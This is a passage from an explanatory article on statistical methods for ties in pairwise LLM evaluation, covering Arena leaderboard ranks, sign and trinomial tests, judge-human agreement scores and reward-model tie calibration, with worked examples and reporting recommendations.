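Mixing votes from different forms can also change ratings. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons of two random models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes have counted toward the leaderboards since May, but only if the user picked a winner. Suppose one model gets 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties against another per 100 ordinary votes, and that in direct chats the users who would have chosen a tie skip the vote. The rating gap is then 70 points in the ordinary votes, 102 in the direct-chat votes, and 86 if half the votes come from each. The gap can therefore widen as direct-chat votes become more common, even if nobody's opinion changes. Arena corrects these votes for a bias toward the model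 on the left and for an advantage to models from the same company as the one in the earlier conversation, but neither correction makes up for the missing ties.

### Tied votes and tied ranks

Leaderboards also call two models tied when their confidence intervals don't show which ranks higher. Readers can infer little from this about how often voters answered "tie". Two models with a very low tie rate can still share a rank because they have few votes, and two models that tie in half of their comparisons can have clearly different ranks.

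Since November 2025, Arena has given every model a unique rank, based on its score, and a "rank spread". The spread comes from the 95% confidence intervals of all the models' scores:

- A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.
- Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

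Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. In this invented example, that definition gives an odd result:

| Model | Confidence interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1495–1505 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1484–1496 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1475–1485 | 3 | 2–3 |

The rank spreads of A and C both include 2, so they count as tied, although A's whole interval is 10 points above C's. Comparing their scores directly, and ignoring the overlap in ranks, is the right way to tell whether A is better than C.

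Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which models can share a rank. Each model's rank is 1 plus the number of models that outperform it and whose intervals don't overlap its own. Here A and B would share first place and C would be second. The form has separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad", but the ranking data contain only 1, 0.5 and 0, so both apparently count as half a win.

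The number of tied ranks can change without any new votes. In July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to comparisons between rarely matched models. This widened the confidence intervals, and Arena warned that more models would share a rank as a result. Collecting more votes narrows the intervals, so fewer models share a rank, but the tie rate stays about the same.

Arena uses "tie" in another way in its optional factuality ranking, launched in July 2026. AI search agents check the claims in both responses. If only one response makes claims the agents can check, and those claims are true overall, Arena scores the pair 0.5 for factuality, which counts as a tie. This tie comes from the scoring rule rather than from a voter, so the same pair may have a clear winner in the human votes.

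### Testing whether a lead could be chance

Suppose that model A beats model B in 45 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 30. The sign test asks how surprising this lead would be if both models were equally likely to win each decisive vote:

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses) = 20 / √70 = 2.39

A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here the p-value is about 0.017, which is the chance of a lead at least this large in either direction if the models were equal.

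An analyst might instead give each model half a win per tie and treat the result as 60 wins out of 100:

z = (60 − 50) / √(100 × 0.25) = 2.0

The p-value is now 0.046. The lead looks less certain because this formula overstates the variance. It treats each of the 100 results as a 0 or 1, and each such result adds 0.25 to the variance. A tie adds nothing because it scores 0.5, the expected average for equal models. The total variance therefore comes only from the 70 decisive votes and is 70 × 0.25 = 17.5. The standard deviation is then 4.18 instead of 5, and 10 / 4.18 gives 2.39 again.

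Dropping ties and counting them as half wins are the same test if the variance is correct. It also doesn't matter whether a "both bad" vote gives each model half a point or, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's coding, nothing, because the difference between the two models is zero either way.

The mistake matters more when there are many ties. With 18 wins, 6 losses and 76 ties, the sign test drops the ties and gives a z-score of 2.45. Counting each tie as half a win turns the result into 56 wins out of 100, which gives a z-score of only 1.2. An analyst using the second method would miss a difference that the votes support.

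The sign test has a blind spot of its own: 45 wins and 25 losses give z = 2.39 whether there are 30 ties or 3,000. With 30 ties, A's wins exceed its losses by 20% of all comparisons, whereas with 3,000 they do so by less than 1%. A report should therefore also give the lead:

lead = (wins − losses) / all answers

With w and l for the shares of wins and losses, and n for the number of answers, an approximate 95% interval is

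lead ± 1.96 × √((w + l − (w − l)²) / n)

The interval also guards against the mistake that Lee warns about, taking an inconclusive result as proof of equality. The last two rows below have the same z but support very different conclusions:

| Wins, losses, ties | z | Lead in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 25, 30 | 2.39 | 20 | 4 to 36 |
| 9, 5, 0 | 1.07 | 29 | −22 to 79 |
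| 9, 5, 86 | 1.07 | 4 | −3 to 11 |

Fourteen votes without a tie cannot rule out a large advantage for either model. Adding 86 ties makes a large advantage unlikely. To show that two models are practically equal, an analyst should decide in advance how large a lead would matter, then check that the 90% interval stays within that limit in both directions. In the last row that interval is about −2 to 10, so the models count as practically equal with a limit of 15 points but not with a limit of 5. This conclusion also depends on the ties being genuine and not a way for annotators to save effort.

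Some tests use the number of ties instead of discarding it. Bian, McAleer and Wong (2011) proposed one in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There Are Many Ties*. It estimates the tie rate from the data, then calculates how often a lead as large as the observed one would occur across all answers, including ties, if wins and losses were equally likely. With 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties, it gives nearly the same p-value as the sign test. The two tests differ when only a few votes are decisive. With 5 wins, no losses and 95 ties, the sign test gives p = 0.063 and the trinomial test gives about 0.044.

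All these tests assume independent votes. If five raters judge the same pair of responses, their votes depend on the same prompt, and treating them as independent makes the result look too certain. An analyst can avoid this by resampling whole prompts, with all their votes, and recalculating the lead each time.

### Agreement between an automatic judge and people

Developers often replace some human raters with a language model that judges which response is better. They check the judge by measuring how often it agrees with a person. The agreement rate depends on whether tied pairs count, and on how much credit the judge gets for answering "tie" when the person picks a winner, or the reverse.

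Suppose people prefer A on 350 of 1,000 pairs, prefer B on 350 and call 300 a tie. The table compares a fairly good judge with three that ignore the responses:

| Judge | Exact matches, all pairs | Half credit if only one side says "tie" | Matches where both name a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ties, right on 80% of pairs with a winner | 56% | 71% | 80% |
| Guesses A or B | 35% | 50% | 50% |
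| Guesses A, B or "tie" | 33% | 55% | 50% |
| Always answers "tie" | 30% | 65% | No score |

The good judge's score ranges from 56% to 80% depending on how ties are counted, even though its answers never change. Half credit is especially easy to misread, because a judge that always answers "tie" scores 65%. In general, that judge scores (1 + t) / 2, where t is the share of pairs on which people tie.

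A well-known paper from 2023 published two scores side by side. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 to compare answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation over two turns. The first setup included all votes, and it counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The second included only votes with a winner. On the first turn of the conversations, the results were:

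| Setup | GPT-4 and human experts | Two human experts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, both with and without ties, so the main finding doesn't depend on whether ties are included. The 85% figure, which people quote more often, covers only the pairs on which both GPT-4 and the expert picked a winner. Part of the increase when ties are excluded comes from the higher baseline for random guessing, and the rest comes from leaving out hard pairs. After adjusting for the baseline, GPT-4 covers 49% of the distance from random guessing to perfect agreement with ties and 70% without them. A judge can also raise its score without ties by answering "tie" whenever it is unsure, because those pairs are then excluded.

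In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 comparisons of research proposals written by AI systems. For each of five criteria, including novelty and feasibility, they could choose a winner, "Tie" or "Both Bad". The ranking counts both "Tie" and "Both Bad" as half a win for each system.

At least two experts judged 3,888 of the pairs. They agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. Alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An alpha that treats every mismatch as equally serious can't be higher than the plain agreement rate, so the 0.61 must come from a version that treats a tie against a win as a smaller disagreement than two opposite winners. That weighting is reasonable, but it means the 0.61 isn't comparable with an alpha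 that treats all mismatches alike.

The best of 14 AI judges reached 72.56% "Soft Accuracy" on overall quality. This score and the 56.8% for two experts probably measure different things, since the name suggests partial credit for near misses. If Soft Accuracy works like the half-credit column above, interpreting it requires knowing the tie rate. A judge that always answered "tie" would then score 65% if 30% of the experts' verdicts were ties, less than 8 points behind the best judge. At a tie rate of 10%, it would score 55%, almost 18 points behind.

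Comparisons between criteria have the same weakness. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report that AI judges did worst on feasibility, and suggest that the judges miss flaws in plausible proposals. This may well be right, but different tie rates can produce a similar pattern. A judge that never declares a tie, and picks the right winner 80% of the time when there is one, would match 64% of all verdicts on a criterion with 20% ties but only 48% on a criterion with 40%, although it is equally good at picking winners on both.

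### Turning scores into ties

A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so under exact matching it gets almost every human tie wrong. The same problem arises in machine translation with programs that score translations. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed that the usual measures of agreement handle ties badly, and that some programs could exploit this to get a better result. They proposed counting how often the program matches the human verdict on all pairs, including ties. The human ties in their data are pairs of translations with equal human quality scores, not pairs that annotators directly marked as ties.

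To make the comparison fair to programs that never tie, they added a step called tie calibration. It picks a threshold ε and treats any pair whose scores differ by ε or less as a tie. The best ε is the one that gives the most matches. In this invented example, a positive difference means that the program scored A higher:

| Score difference | Human verdict | Program's verdict, ε = 0 | Program's verdict, ε = 0.3 |
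|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | A | A |
| −0.7 | B | B | B |
| 0.4 | A | A | A |
| −0.3 | Tie | B | Tie |
| 0.2 | B | A | Tie |
| 0.1 | Tie | A | Tie |

The program matches three of the six human verdicts at ε = 0 and five at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4 the third pair also becomes a tie, and the matches fall to four. The calculation only has to cover zero and the differences in the data, because the verdicts don't change between these values.

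A developer can calibrate a reward model in the same way, using its reward margins and human votes. The pairs used to choose ε should be separate from those used to report the score, or the score will be too high. A threshold chosen on one dataset may also work badly on another, because the best ε depends on the mix of pairs. For a model that ranks close pairs better than chance, the best ε is zero on a dataset without human ties and grows as ties become more common.

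*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests ties without a threshold. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with many equally correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the correct answers should differ from each other by less than they differ from the wrong ones. Here are invented scores from two models:

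| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Green | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Violet | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both models rank all three correct answers above "brown". But Model 1's scores for the correct answers differ by up to 0.9, while violet is only 0.3 above brown, so the model separates red from violet more than it separates violet from a wrong answer. Model 2's scores for the correct answers differ by at most 0.2, and the lowest is 1.4 above brown. The test works for models with different score scales because it compares each model's scores only with one another. A model that gives every answer the same score does badly on this test, though it would do well on a test made only of ties. The researchers constructed these ties from questions with known answers, so a good result doesn't show that a model will give similar scores to two essays when people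 are indifferent between them.

### What to report

Results are much easier to interpret if the report includes the following:

- **Tie and "both bad" rates.** Give the two separately, for each pair of models and each criterion, along with the number of skipped comparisons. Describe the buttons that raters saw, and say if some of the votes come from a form without a tie option.
- **The encoding.** State the number that each answer received, such as 0.5 for a tie, or say that the analysis dropped it. For an agreement score, also say which pairs counted and what credit a near miss received, and give the score of a judge that always answers "tie".
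- **Results under a second encoding.** If the main ranking counts ties as half wins, repeat it without them. If it merges ties with "both bad", repeat it with the two separate, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues did.

The second encoding often changes nothing important. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that generate video with sound, repeated its ranking under 12 combinations of rules, including Davidson's model, Rao and Kupper's model and half wins, and the order of the systems never changed. The ranking also held when the team left out ties from comparisons whose result changed with the order of the two outputs.

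In other cases the size of a result depends heavily on the encoding. Bakshi and colleagues checked their finding about one-sided votes between related models under several treatments of ties. A value of 1 would mean that the votes are only as one-sided as the ratings imply:

| Treatment of ties | Versions of one model | Sizes of one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them, with "both bad" | 1.37 | 1.26 |
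| Davidson's model, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Davidson's model, without "both bad" | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 |

Every way of counting ties gives a number above 1, so the finding that these votes are more one-sided does not depend on the method. The size of the difference does. For versions of one model, it ranges from 19% to 43%, and counting ties as half wins gives less than half of the largest estimate.
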